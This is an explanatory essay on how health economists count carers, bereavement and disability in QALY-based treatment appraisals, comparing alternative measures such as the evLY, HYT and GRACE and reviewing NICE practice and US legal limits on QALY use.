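Illness also affects the people who lift, feed and worry about the patient, but a patient-only QALY total leaves them out. The obvious fix is to measure carers' health too and add it to the total. *Measuring and valuing spillover effects in caregivers and families* (Dang, Tabinga and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies and found that including carers usually makes a treatment look like better value, though in a smaller number of cases it makes the treatment look worse.

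### When living longer lowers the total

Suppose a treatment gives a severely ill patient five more years at a utility weight of 0.2, a gain of 5 × 0.2 = 1 QALY. Caring for the patient lowers the weights of three relatives by 0.1 each, so together they lose 3 × 5 × 0.1 = 1.5 QALYs. The net change is −0.5 QALYs, so a health service that maximizes QALYs should refuse the treatment even if it is free, although everyone's life counts as better than being dead on this measure.

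*Modelling Spillover Effects on Informal Carers* (Mott, Schirrmacher and colleagues, 2023) calls this the carer QALY trap. A health service can avoid the result by ignoring carers' health, but then it gives no credit to anything that makes caring easier. The name comes from the QALY trap described earlier, a similar dilemma about disabled patients.

The problem came up when NICE appraised nusinersen and risdiplam, two drugs for spinal muscular atrophy (SMA), a genetic disease that destroys muscle control. Before there were treatments, babies with type 1 SMA lived for less than two years on average. Including parents' quality of life in the appraisal reduced the QALYs gained, which contributed to a finding of poor value. Patient experts called it "perverse" to imply that parents would be best off if their baby died sooner.

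Roche, which makes risdiplam, funded the work by Mott and colleagues, but the arithmetic is easy to check. The researchers expect totals below zero to be rare, because the carers' combined loss must exceed the patient's own weight. A treatment that also improves the patient's condition tends to help carers. *The Impact of Family Spillover Effects in Economic Evaluation* (2025) used an American model of SMA type 1, in which carers had a weight of 0.484 if the child could not sit and 0.628 if the child could. Counting carers cut the cost per QALY by 54%.

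Whether the trap involves neglect depends on how carers would weigh their own health against the patient's survival. Mott and colleagues think carers are unlikely to want a treatment refused for their sake, but say more research is needed. Pennington and Al-Janabi (2023), in *Modelling Informal Carers' Health-Related Quality of Life*, cite a finding that people valued effects on carers at 74% of the same effects on patients. With that weighting, the relatives' loss would fall to 1.11 QALYs, but the invented treatment would still score −0.11. If a mother would accept years of exhaustion to keep her child alive, this total gives the child's survival much less weight than she would, even though analysts included her health out of concern for her.

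### The assumption about what happens after a death

The negative total depends on what the model assumes about carers after the patient dies. Most of NICE's models compare carers with people who aren't caring for anyone, and assume that carers return to that level of health when the patient dies. A father whose baby dies therefore gains 0.1 a year, because the model includes the strain of caring but not the grief.

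Some models instead add each carer's whole utility weight for as long as the patient lives, and nothing afterwards. If the three relatives each have a weight of 0.8 while caring, they contribute 3 × 5 × 0.8 = 12 QALYs, and the same treatment scores +13. But this treats bereaved relatives as if they had died too. A NICE committee rejected the method for that reason when it reappraised ataluren, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The usual method gave a loss for carers, so the committee discussed the effects on them without quantifying those effects.

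Counting grief might avoid both extremes. Landfeldt and Sandhu, whose argument Pennington and colleagues describe, suggested that the trap would disappear if bereavement lowered carers' health by enough and for long enough. Suppose each relative's weight is lower by g for the rest of their life after the death. Five more years with the patient also spare the three relatives five years of grief, so the treatment's total is

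1 − 1.5 + (3 × 5 × g)

This is above zero if g is more than about 0.033. But if grief lowers a relative's weight for only a year, the treatment only postpones that year, so the total hardly changes, apart from a small gain because analysts count later losses slightly less. The result therefore depends more on how long grief lasts than on how severe it is.

### What the household survey measured

Pennington and colleagues designed their UK household study, described earlier, partly to settle this. It found first-year losses of about 0.03 to 0.04. Permanent losses of that size would be roughly enough to escape the trap in the invented case, but these had faded by around the third year.

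The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a widow's score falls from 0.78 to 0.74 while the scores of similar people who have lost nobody fall from 0.80 to 0.79. The estimated effect of bereavement is the difference between the two falls, or −0.03. This comparison removes the effect of ageing and of any constant gap between the groups. They also adjusted for age, sex, education, income and long-term illness. Their data included 1,447 bereaved carers and 721 other bereaved people.

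They concluded that counting grief would not remove the trap and that models should include carers' health only until the patient dies. They accept that this can produce an "unpalatable" result, but they think the problem lies in how models include carers, not in the finding.

The study's results may mean that bereavement does less lasting damage to health than people assume. The researchers repeated the analysis with the General Health Questionnaire, a broader measure of well-being, and again found no clear effect after two years. Other research has also found that the effects typically resolve within two years. These are averages, however, and some people grieve intensely for much longer.

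The other reading is that a health questionnaire misses most of what a bereaved person has lost. The answers that changed most were about social life, feeling downhearted, and emotional problems interfering with daily activities, while answers about pain and energy barely changed. A widower who is working and seeing friends again could miss his wife every day and still give the same answers as before she fell ill.

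A carer's score may also combine grief with relief from exhausting work, so a small fall could hide a large loss. But relief probably isn't the main reason the fall was small, because people who gave no care had no such relief, and their scores fell by only 0.01 more than carers' scores did.

The two readings are compatible. The survey is good evidence that most bereaved people's health recovers. It doesn't measure how much they would give to have the person back, which is closer to what we'd have to know to test for neglect. Pennington and colleagues acknowledge something similar when they cite Eva Kittay's essays about caring for her dependent child. Kittay wrote that the worst moment of her life was when she feared her child would die, not when she heard the diagnosis.

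### Parents who have lost a child

The study is least informative about the families for whom the trap has caused the most trouble. About 62% of the bereaved had lost a spouse or partner. Only 47 had lost a child, and only 12 of those children were under 16.

The argument that treatment only delays a family's grief is also weaker for children. A child whose treatment succeeds may outlive both parents, who then never grieve for that child. The family the child has as an adult will grieve one day, but probably for an old person. In the survey, adults whose parent died lost less health than people whose spouse died.

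Earlier research on bereaved parents, which Pennington and colleagues summarize, suggests longer-lasting effects. Camacho and colleagues surveyed 256 parents whose babies had died around the time of birth. The parents' EQ-5D scores differed from the general population's by 26% in the first six months and by between 9% and 14% from one to ten years after the death. Song and colleagues compared 233 American couples who had lost a child with 229 who had not, and found that scores were 0.04 lower among the bereaved about 20 years after the death. If that reduction were permanent, the invented treatment would score +0.1 instead of −0.5. But when Song and colleagues took the cause of death into account, the difference was significant only for violent deaths. Neither study had measured the parents' health before the death.

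The more recent *Assessing the impact of grief on quality of life* (Riley, Mulé and colleagues, 2023) describes a plan to send a survey to about 880 American parents who had lost a child to type 1 spinal muscular atrophy (SMA). The survey would combine a general health questionnaire with a separate scale for prolonged grief, which covers symptoms such as longing and loss of identity. *Mental Health, Quality of Life, and Work Functioning of Parents of Children* (Lavelle, Riley and colleagues) reports the results from 70 parents. They had significantly lower utility weights than Americans of the same age and sex, and significantly more of them had mild to moderate anxiety, but their rates of major depression were no higher than normal.

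These weights came from the SF-6D, the measure used in the UK survey. So a general questionnaire can detect at least some of the harm when a child dies, and the small effect in the UK survey may be partly due to who took part. But 70 parents is a small share of 880, and those who answered may have been doing better or worse than the rest. The study also compared their health with that of the general population, not with their own earlier health. The team included staff from Genentech, which sells risdiplam.

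Lavelle and colleagues want economic evaluations to explore including bereavement, but doing so might not change many results. Gao, Ellicott and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of the Bereavement Factor Method on Caregiver Spillover on Cost-Utility Models*, added bereavement to a model of childhood SMA. They assumed that one carer per child would lose 0.10 QALYs in the first year after a death and 0.03 in the second, much more than the UK survey found. Including these losses increased the total gain from treatment from 1,077.8 to 1,081.8 QALYs, or less than 0.4%. Extending the grief to eight years added another 0.39%. When a treatment's other benefits are this large, any plausible figure for the health effects of grief will be a small part of the total.

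### How NICE treats carers and grief

In its manual, NICE asks for all relevant health effects, including those on carers. *Including carer health related quality of life in NICE health technology assessments* points out that NICE wants evidence of a "substantial" effect on carers but doesn't define "substantial". Before publishing the manual in 2022, NICE considered advice to count only the primary carer and leave out bereavement.

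*Approaches used to model patient and carer health-related quality of life* found that NICE took account of carers' quality of life in 30.6% of rare-disease cases. In 29 of these, the final model included a number for the effect on carers, and in four the committee only discussed it. The numbers were often indirect guesses. Only one of the 29 models used carers' own answers to the EQ-5D questionnaire from a relevant study. More than half relied on written descriptions of carers' lives or on data from carers of people with a different illness, such as multiple sclerosis.

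NICE's standard appraisals, which cover more common treatments, include carers much less often than its separate programme for very rare diseases. According to Pennington and Al-Janabi, 5.7% of standard appraisals included carers between 2019 and 2022, up from 2.9% over the previous two decades. In the rare-disease programme, the share rose from 50% to 78%.

The rejected bereavement figure mentioned earlier, which lowered one estimate from £36,360 to £33,201 per QALY, came from that programme's appraisal of a treatment for a severe inherited immune deficiency. NICE still recommended the treatment, and the programme's limit is £100,000 per QALY or more, according to *Uncertainties in evaluating the health-related quality of life and disease burden*. Two of the three bereavement figures NICE has accepted were losses of 0.04 and 0.037, close to the first-year loss later found in the UK survey.

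Committees have also rejected figures for carers' health because of the result they produced. When a committee assessed asfotase alfa, a treatment for the rare metabolic disease hypophosphatasia, it rejected the company's figures for carers of patients who became ill around birth or in infancy, because longer survival led to a smaller QALY gain. It accepted a figure for carers of patients who became ill later in childhood, where this problem did not arise. Both decisions seem humane, but a committee that always decided this way would count carers' health only when it favoured the treatment.

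In 2026 the dispute shifted to the EQ-5D questionnaire. NICE had turned down two Alzheimer's drugs, lecanemab and donanemab, and their manufacturers appealed. In its appeal letter, Lilly (2025), which makes donanemab, objected to the committee's distinction between carers' health-related quality of life and their general quality of life. Alzheimer Europe's *NICE to reconsider lecanemab and donanemab following successful appeals* reports that the appeal panels upheld the complaints about carers. In the lecanemab case, the panel found the committee's assessment unreasonable, given the weight of evidence that the EQ-5D "grossly underestimated" the disease's impact on carers.

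This supports the second reading of the bereavement results, at least for dementia. A questionnaire about mobility and pain can miss much of what happens to a woman whose husband no longer recognises her. Questions about relationships or feeling supported might suit her better. NICE DSU's *Carer utilities in Alzheimer's Disease* describes a May 2026 report for NICE that examined whether the EQ-5D is adequate for these carers. NICE has also started work on new guidance about when and how to include carers, according to its *Modular updates* page.

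### Caring for someone and caring about them

The usual methods make caring either entirely bad for carers or entirely good for them. Pennington, Davis and Cranmer (2025), in *Caring for and Caring about in Economic Evaluation*, propose separating two effects that earlier researchers had already distinguished. The *family effect* comes from caring about someone. In UK household data, when a patient's score rose by 0.1, their carer's rose by about 0.012, a ratio of 0.123. The *caregiving effect* comes from the work of looking after someone, which can lower a carer's health or sometimes improve it. For each year the patient lives, a carer contributes

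(0.123 × the patient's utility weight) + the caregiving effect

and both parts become zero when the patient dies.

Analysts often know only a carer's total loss, so they have to subtract the part caused by distress about the patient's illness and treat the rest as the caregiving effect. In the invented case, each relative is 0.1 below people who aren't carers. The patient is 0.8 below full health, so distress accounts for 0.123 × 0.8 = 0.098 of that loss, which leaves a caregiving effect of only about −0.002. The family effect is 0.123 × 0.2 = 0.025. Adding the two effects, each relative gains about 0.023 for every year the patient lives. Over five years the three relatives gain about 0.35 QALYs, and the treatment scores about +1.35 instead of −0.5.

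Pennington, Davis and Cranmer applied all three methods to published models of real or proposed treatments, assuming one carer per patient.

| QALYs gained from treatment | Duchenne muscular dystrophy | SMA | Alzheimer's disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 11.67 | 10.89 | 0.34 |
| Carers, counting their whole weight while the patient lives | 5.70 | 13.14 | 0.28 |
| Carers, counting only their loss from caring | −0.62 | −0.40 | 0.01 |
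| Carers, counting family and caregiving effects | 1.15 | 1.48 | 0.05 |

The new method gives more believable results, and it counts relatives' wish for the patient to live. But it can still give a negative score to a treatment that keeps the patient alive. When analysts calculate the caregiving effect as a remainder, the method in effect credits each relative with about 0.12 for every year the patient lives, then subtracts the usual loss. If the three relatives each lost 0.2 a year instead of 0.1, the invented treatment would again score slightly below zero.

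That credit is also hard to reconcile with the bereavement survey. The ratio of 0.123 comes from carers of living patients, and the method extends it to death. If the ratio held after a death, someone who gave no care but lost a household member with a weight of 0.6 would lose 0.123 × 0.6 = 0.07 a year for as long as that person would have lived. The survey, which used the same health measure, found a loss of about 0.04 in the first year and no clear loss by the third. So the method produces reasonable totals partly by assuming a lasting loss that the survey did not find. The ratio is also uncertain. Using another study's figure of 0.064 reduces the gain for Duchenne carers from 1.15 to 0.31 QALYs.

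Nearly every patient has relatives who care about them, whether or not those relatives provide care. Pennington, Davis and Cranmer point out that if NICE counted the family effect for everyone, it should also pay less per QALY, for example £17,809 instead of £20,000, because the patients who lose out when money goes elsewhere also have families. If each relative counted equally, a year in full health would be worth about 1.37 QALYs for a patient with three close relatives and 1 for a patient with none, so having no close family would weaken a patient's claim to treatment. Pennington and Al-Janabi mention a proposal to use average family sizes instead, which would protect isolated patients but ignore how many people would grieve for each patient.

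## Fixes that change the measure

Adding relatives to the total makes a patient's claim to treatment depend on how many people care about them. Other fixes leave relatives out and change how analysts value the patient's own years. Most respond to the complaint that the QALY gives less credit for extending a disabled person's life. That complaint now has legal force in the United States, where the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 lets Medicare negotiate the prices of some drugs but bars it from using evidence that treats extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person as worth less than extending anyone else's.

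The earlier example, in which treatment gives two patients ten more years of life each, is a good test. A woman with a lasting disability, at a utility weight of 0.6, gains 6 QALYs, while a man in full health gains 10. A health service that pays up to $100,000 per QALY would therefore buy an $800,000 treatment only for the man.

### The equal value life-year

In 1999 Erik Nord and colleagues proposed counting every added year of life at a weight of 1. ICER, the American nonprofit that assesses drugs, later adapted the idea into the *equal value life-year* (evLY), which uses 0.851, the average weight among American adults. As Campbell, Whittington and Pearson explain in *An Alternative Measure of Health for Value Assessment* (2023), the gain from a treatment that extends life is

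(0.851 × years added) + (change in utility weight × years the patient would have lived anyway)

The woman's own weight no longer affects the value of her added years, so she and the man both gain 8.51 evLYs. The gap closes partly because his years now count for less.

For the same reason, the evLY gives no extra credit for better health during the added years. If the treatment also cured her disability, her gain would rise from 6 to 10 QALYs but stay at 8.51 evLYs. The National Council on Disability's *Alternatives to QALY-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analysis for Determining the Value of Prescription Drugs* (2022) describes a dispute over this. A disability organisation objected that the evLY ignores improvements in quality of life, and a group of economists replied that it includes them. Each side is partly right, because the evLY counts improvements in the years a patient would have lived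 anyway but not in the added years.

The new weight can reverse a decision. In the Duchenne model, a drug that only postponed death for 13-year-olds was not worth having even if it was free, because an extra year of life was valued at less than the $45,000 their care would cost. At $150,000 per evLY, that year is valued at about $128,000.

Most of ICER's results changed much less. Between 2019 and 2021 it calculated both evLYs and QALYs for 11 drugs, in 32 comparisons with other treatments. The gain in evLYs was larger than the gain in QALYs in 21 comparisons and identical in the other 11 comparisons, where the drug did not extend life. On average, the gain in evLYs was 16% larger. Campbell and colleagues therefore estimate that a limit of $84,000 per evLY matches one of $100,000 per QALY. All three authors worked for ICER, which promotes the evLY and benefits if switching to it looks like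 a modest change. The arithmetic is simple, but the average depends on which drugs ICER assessed.

The spending limit matters as much as the measure. At $100,000 per evLY, the service would buy the $800,000 treatment for both patients. At $84,000, each patient's 8.51 evLYs are worth about $715,000, so it would buy the treatment for neither. Campbell and colleagues think it reasonable to keep existing limits, given how uncertain these analyses are. But a service with a fixed budget would then have to cut something else. The lower limit avoids those cuts but disadvantages people whose treatment improves their health without extending their lives. For someone who would have lived ten years anyway, curing the same disability yields 4 QALYs or 4 evLYs, and the most the service would pay falls from $400,000 to $336,000.

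The evLY can also rank two treatments differently depending on which one is the standard. Suppose treatment A gives 20 years at a weight of 0.9, and treatment B gives 22.4 years at 0.8. If A is the standard treatment and B is new, B scores higher, 18.04 to 18. If B is the standard treatment, A adds no years, so the calculation reverts to ordinary QALYs and A scores higher, 18 to 17.92. The example comes from Campbell and colleagues themselves, who recommend reporting both measures and relying more on deliberation when the two measures differ on whether a treatment does any good. The researchers found no such difference in ICER's 32 comparisons.

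### Health Years in Total

Basu, Carlson and Veenstra, in *Health Years in Total*, try to restore the credit that equal value of life removes. Their measure (HYT) adds length and quality of life instead of multiplying them:

years added + (change in utility weight × all years lived with the new treatment)

The woman gains 10 HYTs, the same as the man. If the treatment also cured her disability, she would gain 10 + (0.4 × 10) = 14. To get the 0.4, the analyst has to assume that her weight would have been 0.6 during years when, without treatment, she would have been dead.

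A single year can now yield up to 2 units, so the price limit per unit has to fall further. Basu and colleagues match $150,000 per QALY to $89,000 per HYT. The blog Healthcare Economist reports their match for $100,000 per QALY as $74,000 per HYT, and notes that treatments that only improve quality of life therefore lose value. The ten-year cure for someone who would have lived anyway is still worth 4 units, but the service would now pay only $296,000 for it. Many people who need such treatments are also disabled, for example by arthritis.

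HYT also has a consistency problem. ISPOR, a professional society for health economists, summarizes work by Paulden and colleagues on both measures in *Logical Inconsistencies in the Health Years in Total and Equal Value*. The researchers show that under HYT, a committee's preference between two drugs can change because a third becomes available. They would rather keep the QALY and give extra weight to gains for particular groups, though they accept that choosing those weights is difficult.

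Lakdawalla and Doctor (2024) prove in *A principled approach to non-discrimination in cost-effectiveness* that when the standard treatment improves, both the evLY and HYT can count the longer survival as a benefit for healthier patients and a harm for disabled ones. Their invented examples don't show how often this would happen with real drugs.

### GRACE

Lakdawalla and Doctor prefer generalized risk-adjusted cost-effectiveness (GRACE), which Lakdawalla helped develop. With the ordinary QALY, a rise in quality of life from 0.1 to 0.2 counts the same as a rise from 0.8 to 0.9. With GRACE, the improvement can count for more when the person is sicker. If utility were the square root of quality of life, for example, the first rise would be worth about 2.4 times as much as the second. GRACE also assigns extra value to treatments with more predictable results, because most people dislike taking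 risks with their health.

For added years of life, the gain is

years added × (utility after treatment ÷ utility before the illness)

If the woman was disabled long before she fell ill, the two utilities are equal and she gains 10, the same as the man.

The division comes from asking how much people would pay. In the model, poor health makes other spending less enjoyable, so a disabled person gives up less by spending money on treatment. This exactly offsets the lower value the model gives to her added years. So GRACE treats her equally by assuming she gets less than other people out of both life and money. The assumption about money is open to doubt, since a person who can't walk may get a great deal out of a better wheelchair or taxis. *Quality adjusted life years based on health and consumption* (Cookson, Skarda and colleagues, 2020) describes the evidence on how health affects the value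 of spending as limited and mixed.

Lakdawalla and Doctor prove equal treatment only under certain conditions. One is that the disability lowers quality of life by the same percentage before the illness and after treatment. Suppose the woman was in full health, with a utility of 1, until the accident that both disabled her and put her life in danger. If her utility after treatment is 0.6, she gains 10 × 0.6 = 6, the same as under the QALY. John Harris had this kind of patient in mind when he described double jeopardy. For a boy with Duchenne, whose illness and disability are the same thing, the result depends on which moment the analyst treats as "before".

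The USC Schaeffer Center (2025), where Lakdawalla and Doctor work, says GRACE is a legal alternative where American law bars the QALY. That claim is hard to reconcile with the accident case, and Lakdawalla and Doctor say GRACE does not always avoid discrimination. The National Council on Disability welcomed the higher value GRACE gives to improvements in disabled people's lives, but wanted more analysis of the features it keeps from the QALY, including its reliance on the preferences of a "representative individual".

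### Severity weights

NICE still uses QALYs but multiplies them when patients are very ill. In *Quantifying Disease Severity in Health Technology Assessment in Japan*, Enami, Yuasa and Ikeda (2025) describe how severity is calculated. Analysts estimate how many QALYs a typical person of the same age and sex can expect, then subtract the number the patient can expect under existing treatment to get the absolute shortfall. They divide this by the typical person's total to get the proportional shortfall.

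| Absolute shortfall | Proportional shortfall | Each QALY gained counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Under 12 | Under 85% | 1 |
| 12 to under 18 | 85% to under 95% | 1.2 |
| 18 or more | 95% or more | 1.7 |

If the two shortfalls give different weights, the higher one applies. At a limit of £20,000 per QALY, a weight of 1.7 lets NICE pay up to £34,000. Norway and the Netherlands raise the price limit instead. According to *The value of health and well-being from a societal perspective*, the Dutch limit generally ranges from €20,000 per QALY for mild diseases to €80,000 for severe ones.

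These rules address a different complaint, that a QALY should count for more when it goes to someone who is badly off. They widen the gap between the two patients from 4 QALYs to 6.8 weighted QALYs. Both patients would die without treatment, so both have a proportional shortfall of 100% and a weight of 1.7, which raises her 6 QALYs to 10.2 and his 10 to 17.

The weights help her more if neither patient is about to die. Suppose a typical person of their age can expect 20 QALYs, and each patient has ten years left without treatment. He can expect 10 QALYs, a shortfall of 10, so his weight is 1. She can expect 6, a shortfall of 14, so her weight is 1.2. Ten more years would then count as 7.2 QALYs for her and 10 for him.

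The results also depend on assumptions about the patients. Enami and colleagues, two of whom work for Pfizer, applied NICE's rule to 25 groups of patients for whom Japan had assessed a drug. On the manufacturers' figures, 10 groups qualified for extra weight, 6 of them for the highest weight, compared with 7 and 3 on public analysts' figures. In three groups, the absolute shortfall reached the top band only on the figures from manufacturers, who assumed younger patients. One manufacturer assumed an average age of 41, while the public analysts assumed 60.

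### Comparing people and comparing futures

The QALY uses the same weight to compare two futures for one person and to compare one person's claim with another's. Suppose the weight of 0.6 is the woman's own valuation, meaning she considers six healthy years as good as ten with her disability. The next table gives her total with and without a cure, the man's total, and the number of healthy years that each measure treats as equal to her ten disabled ones. The GRACE figures assume that she was disabled before she became ill and that utility is proportional to the weight.

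| Measure | Her ten years, still disabled | Her ten years, cured | His ten healthy years | Healthy years equal to her ten disabled ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QALY | 6 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| QALY with NICE's weight | 10.2 | 17 | 17 | 6 |
| evLY | 8.51 | 8.51 | 8.51 | 10 |
| HYT | 10 | 14 | 10 | 7.1 |
| GRACE | 10 | 16.7 | 10 | 6 |

The evLY ranks ten years with a disability above nine healthy years, even for a patient who would choose the nine. Lakdawalla and Doctor cite a proof by Hasman and Østerdal that any ranking which values everyone's added years equally can reject a policy that everyone prefers. Beckstead and Ord described the same mistake in the case of Beth, who would rather have 35 years with her sight than 60 without it.

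HYT and GRACE would both give her the nine healthy years. But they also count ten healthy years as worth more for her than for him, only because she used to be disabled. Any measure must do this if it counts her ten disabled years the same as his ten healthy ones and also counts her ten years as worth more if she is cured. Some people would welcome this as priority for someone who has had a harder life. Others would find it odd for a hospital with a single dose to favour her, since the two patients would be equally healthy for the next ten years.

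Members of the public who have studied these measures don't clearly prefer the repaired ones. In *Public deliberation on health gain measures*, Lin, Lavelle and colleagues (2024) taught 20 people in Boston about nine measures and asked for a ranking. Patients and carers met separately at first and ranked the QALY first and the evLY third. After everyone deliberated together, the final ranking had the QALY first, HYT seventh and the evLY eighth. Participants said they wanted measures that were easy to understand, which may have counted against both repairs. They also wanted patients to supply the values. One participant described a mother who was bedridden near the end of her life but could still laugh, eat and see her grandchildren, and considered that a good life. Twenty people, most of them with graduate degrees, aren't representative of the public, but their ranking is a reason not to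 assume that patients want the evLY.

### Questionnaires about more than health

All these formulas take the utility weight as given. If a hospital starts drawing the curtains when nurses wash patients, and the questionnaire records no improvement, multiplying the gain by 1.7 still gives zero. Broader measures change the questions instead.

Palliative care has the most obvious need for a different measure. For *QALY-time* (2020), Wichmann, Goltstein and colleagues held two meetings with a total of 17 clinicians, policymakers and researchers. Most agreed that the EQ-5D questionnaire is inappropriate for dying patients, partly because it omits psychological and spiritual needs. Some suggested using a specialised questionnaire and converting its results into EQ-5D scores. Wichmann and colleagues doubt that this would work, because the two kinds of questionnaire overlap so little. Two wards that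 differed only in how much dignity they gave patients would have the same EQ-5D score after conversion.

The experts also suggested measuring *capabilities*, an idea from the economist Amartya Sen, who defines well-being by what people are able to be and do. This suits disability better than questions about walking do because, as one expert put it, a limp doesn't matter much to someone who is happy with it. The ICECAP questionnaires follow this approach, and of all these measures they come closest to covering the missing goods. The version for people near the end of life includes direct questions about dignity and about love and affection. The ICECAP-CPM is for people close to a dying patient, so it could record some of a visiting ban's effect on a family.

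But asking about dignity is not enough to detect changes in it. In the Austrian study by Saly and colleagues described earlier, most patients already chose the top answer to both questions, so the scale could show little improvement if care got better. The scale might work better on an ordinary ward, where patients' answers would probably vary more.

The EQ Health and Wellbeing instrument, from the group behind the EQ-5D, adds questions about things like loneliness and control over daily life. It could detect isolation that the EQ-5D misses, but it has no question about bereavement, so it would detect grief only through its effects on mood and daily life.

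Life-satisfaction measures use people's ratings of their lives as a whole instead of a list of goods. One WELLBY is a change of one point in life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. If a widow's rating was 8 before her husband died, and is 5 in the first year afterward and 7 in the second, she has lost 4 WELLBYs. Because the rating covers her whole life, it can reflect grief that a health questionnaire would miss. But if her rating returns to 8 in the third year, the measure records no loss for that year, even if she still misses her husband every day.

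Disabled people report being about as satisfied with their lives as anyone else, so a measure based on satisfaction would recreate the QALY trap. It would value extending their lives almost as much as extending anyone else's, but it would give little credit for curing a disability.

Another approach is to build a broader score from separate measures. Cookson and colleagues combine health with consumption, meaning roughly what a person can afford:

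utility weight for health + value of consumption − 1

A good standard of living has a value of 1. The measure was designed for policies such as alcohol taxes, which affect both health and income, and not mainly for choosing treatments. A health service that did use it to choose treatments would count the woman's ten years as 6 if she had a good standard of living. If she were poor and her consumption had a value of 0.7, each year would count as 0.6 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.3, and her ten years as 3.

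Cookson and colleagues suggest analysts could also adjust the score for loneliness. That would give proper credit to a befriending scheme, but it would make saving a lonely person's life count for less. The same would happen with dignity, or any other good that analysts add to the value of a year, unless they also give added years a fixed weight, as the evLY does.

A further problem is that QALYs count short-lived improvements for little. If a perfect questionnaire showed that better care had raised a dying man's quality score from 0.3 to 0.8 for his last two weeks, the gain would be 0.5 × 14 ÷ 365, or about 0.02 QALYs, worth less than £400 at £20,000 per QALY. Wichmann and colleagues brought together experts who discussed evidence that people value time differently as death approaches. The experts thought the quality score should reflect this, but did not settle how.

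### Which complaints a better number has answered

Rand and Kesselheim sorted the criticisms of the QALY in 113 articles into ten categories (Healthcare Economist, 2021). Changes to the measure have largely answered one famous criticism, that extending a disabled person's life counts for less. The evLY is the simplest answer to it, and the only one of the three alternatives to the QALY that ICER routinely calculates. It also counts keeping someone alive as a gain even when the public rates their condition as worse than death. It makes the carer QALY trap much rarer, because relatives' combined losses would have to exceed 0.851 a year to cancel out the patient's survival. Severity weights have partly answered the complaint that the QALY ignores how badly off patients are.

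Another of Rand and Kesselheim's categories covers problems with how questionnaires measure health. These include the difficulty children and people with dementia have in reporting their own health, the questionnaires' insensitivity to particular conditions, and definitions of quality of life that exclude some of what matters. The evLY, HYT, GRACE and severity weights still have all of these problems, because analysts start from the same questionnaires. As the National Council on Disability points out, analysts also often still use the general public's values, although nothing in the formulas requires this.

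Older people gain little from any of the formulas. *The application of the QALY measure in the assessment of the effects*, a review of the QALY's use with older populations, lists their shorter life expectancy among the reasons they gain fewer QALYs. Valuing every added year equally doesn't give them more years to gain. The review also lists the QALY's omission of everything beyond health. The broader questionnaires cover relationships better and, to a lesser extent, dignity. For grief, they can record only what survivors report about their own lives, and only if someone decides to include the survivors.

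## Fixes that limit what the measure may decide

A government that distrusts the QALY can restrict where officials use it without changing the formula, as the United States has done by law. England lets committees overrule the QALY result. American regulators sometimes calculate how large an unmeasured benefit would have to be to justify a policy's cost.

### Oregon's ranked list

In the early 1990s Oregon wanted to extend Medicaid, the public insurance programme for poor Americans, to more people while covering fewer treatments. A state commission ranked pairs of conditions and treatments, and Medicaid would stop paying for those near the bottom. The plan needed approval from the federal Department of Health and Human Services, which refused it in August 1992 (HHS, 1992), a month after the Americans with Disabilities Act came into force.

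The department objected mainly to a telephone survey in which Oregon residents had rated quality of life. The commission itself had noticed that the answers showed the familiar bias against life with a disability. Oregon argued that the survey had only a limited effect on the ranking. But the state's own statistics showed that replacing the survey's values with a constant 0.5 would move more than 120 treatments at least 30 places, and one of them 161 places.

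The commissioners had also moved treatments by hand to reflect community values such as "ability to function", which the department thought favoured people without disabilities. Their list covered liver transplants for cirrhosis unless alcohol had caused it, a distinction with no apparent medical basis. The department told Oregon to redo the ranking without these features. It did not object to rationing itself, and said Oregon could still consider the cost of treatment.

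The department approved a revised plan in March 1993. According to Education Week's *State News Roundup* (1993), the plan ranked 688 treatments by effectiveness, and 71 national advocacy groups had written to President Clinton to oppose it.

Campaigners now often describe the 1992 decision as a ruling against QALYs, although the department's stated objections were to the survey and the adjustments. The decision did not keep QALYs out of Oregon permanently. In a letter published by AAKP (2022), a kidney patients' association, 62 organisations complained that the state was defending its use of QALYs. Tony Coelho, who describes himself as the original author of the Americans with Disabilities Act, said in testimony published by the campaign group PIPC that he had spent years citing Oregon as a state that did not use QALYs before learning that it was using them "behind closed doors".

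Oregon must phase out its ranked list in its current form by 1 January 2027, according to a presentation to the Oregon Legislature, though it may still use the list's clinical criteria to help decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. A 2026 state bill would replace the ranking by comparative benefit with decisions based on medical necessity.

That may be fairer, but it will be harder to check. Suppose a woman can get around her flat in a manual wheelchair but needs a powered one to visit her sister. An official who decides whether the powered chair is necessary has to judge how much those visits matter. The ranking contained numbers, so the federal government could see what happened when 0.5 replaced the survey's values, but nobody can run that check on a judgement the official never wrote down.

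### Federal limits and their gaps

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars Medicare, which insures older and many disabled Americans, from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what it covers or how much it pays. The ban did not cover state Medicaid programmes or private insurers. In a second letter from 2022, AAKP and other groups said that many states cited QALY-based evidence in their Medicaid decisions. DPCMA's *QALY Ban Bill a sign of how far we've come*, an editorial by the head of a Massachusetts disability group, describes how CVS, a pharmacy company, once offered to let insurance plans refuse any drug that cost more than $100,000 per QALY. CVS withdrew the offer under public pressure.

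A federal disability rule issued in 2024 covered many more organisations, because it applied to those receiving money from the health department. It prohibited them from denying someone a service, or offering it on worse terms, by using a measure that gives less value to extending life because of disability. The rule did not ban the QALY by name, and researchers could still use it. The department also declined to forbid measures that value improvements in quality of life, reasoning that these often help disabled people.

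Under the rule, a Medicaid programme could not buy ten more years of life for the healthy man in the earlier example but refuse them to the disabled woman because he would gain 10 QALYs and she would gain 6. But if she would live ten years anyway and another treatment would cure her disability, the programme could still count her gain of 4 QALYs as a reason to pay for it. Officials could therefore use her utility weight to compare two futures for her, but not to value her survival less than his. Formulas such as the equal value life-year (evLY) try to do something similar with arithmetic.

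The department rejected some commenters' arguments that the QALY is harmless when it is only one step in a decision, or when generous credit for better quality of life makes up for the penalty on life extension. It also said that disability law covers discrimination through algorithms and artificial intelligence, so a hospital could not avoid the law by having software make the comparison.

Such limits are hard to enforce. The department gave the example of a state official who reads a study listing several possible prices for a drug. Some of the prices were calculated with a measure that discounts disabled people's lives. The official is allowed to use the other prices to negotiate with the manufacturer, but she has seen all of them, and an outsider would struggle to tell which one influenced her offer.

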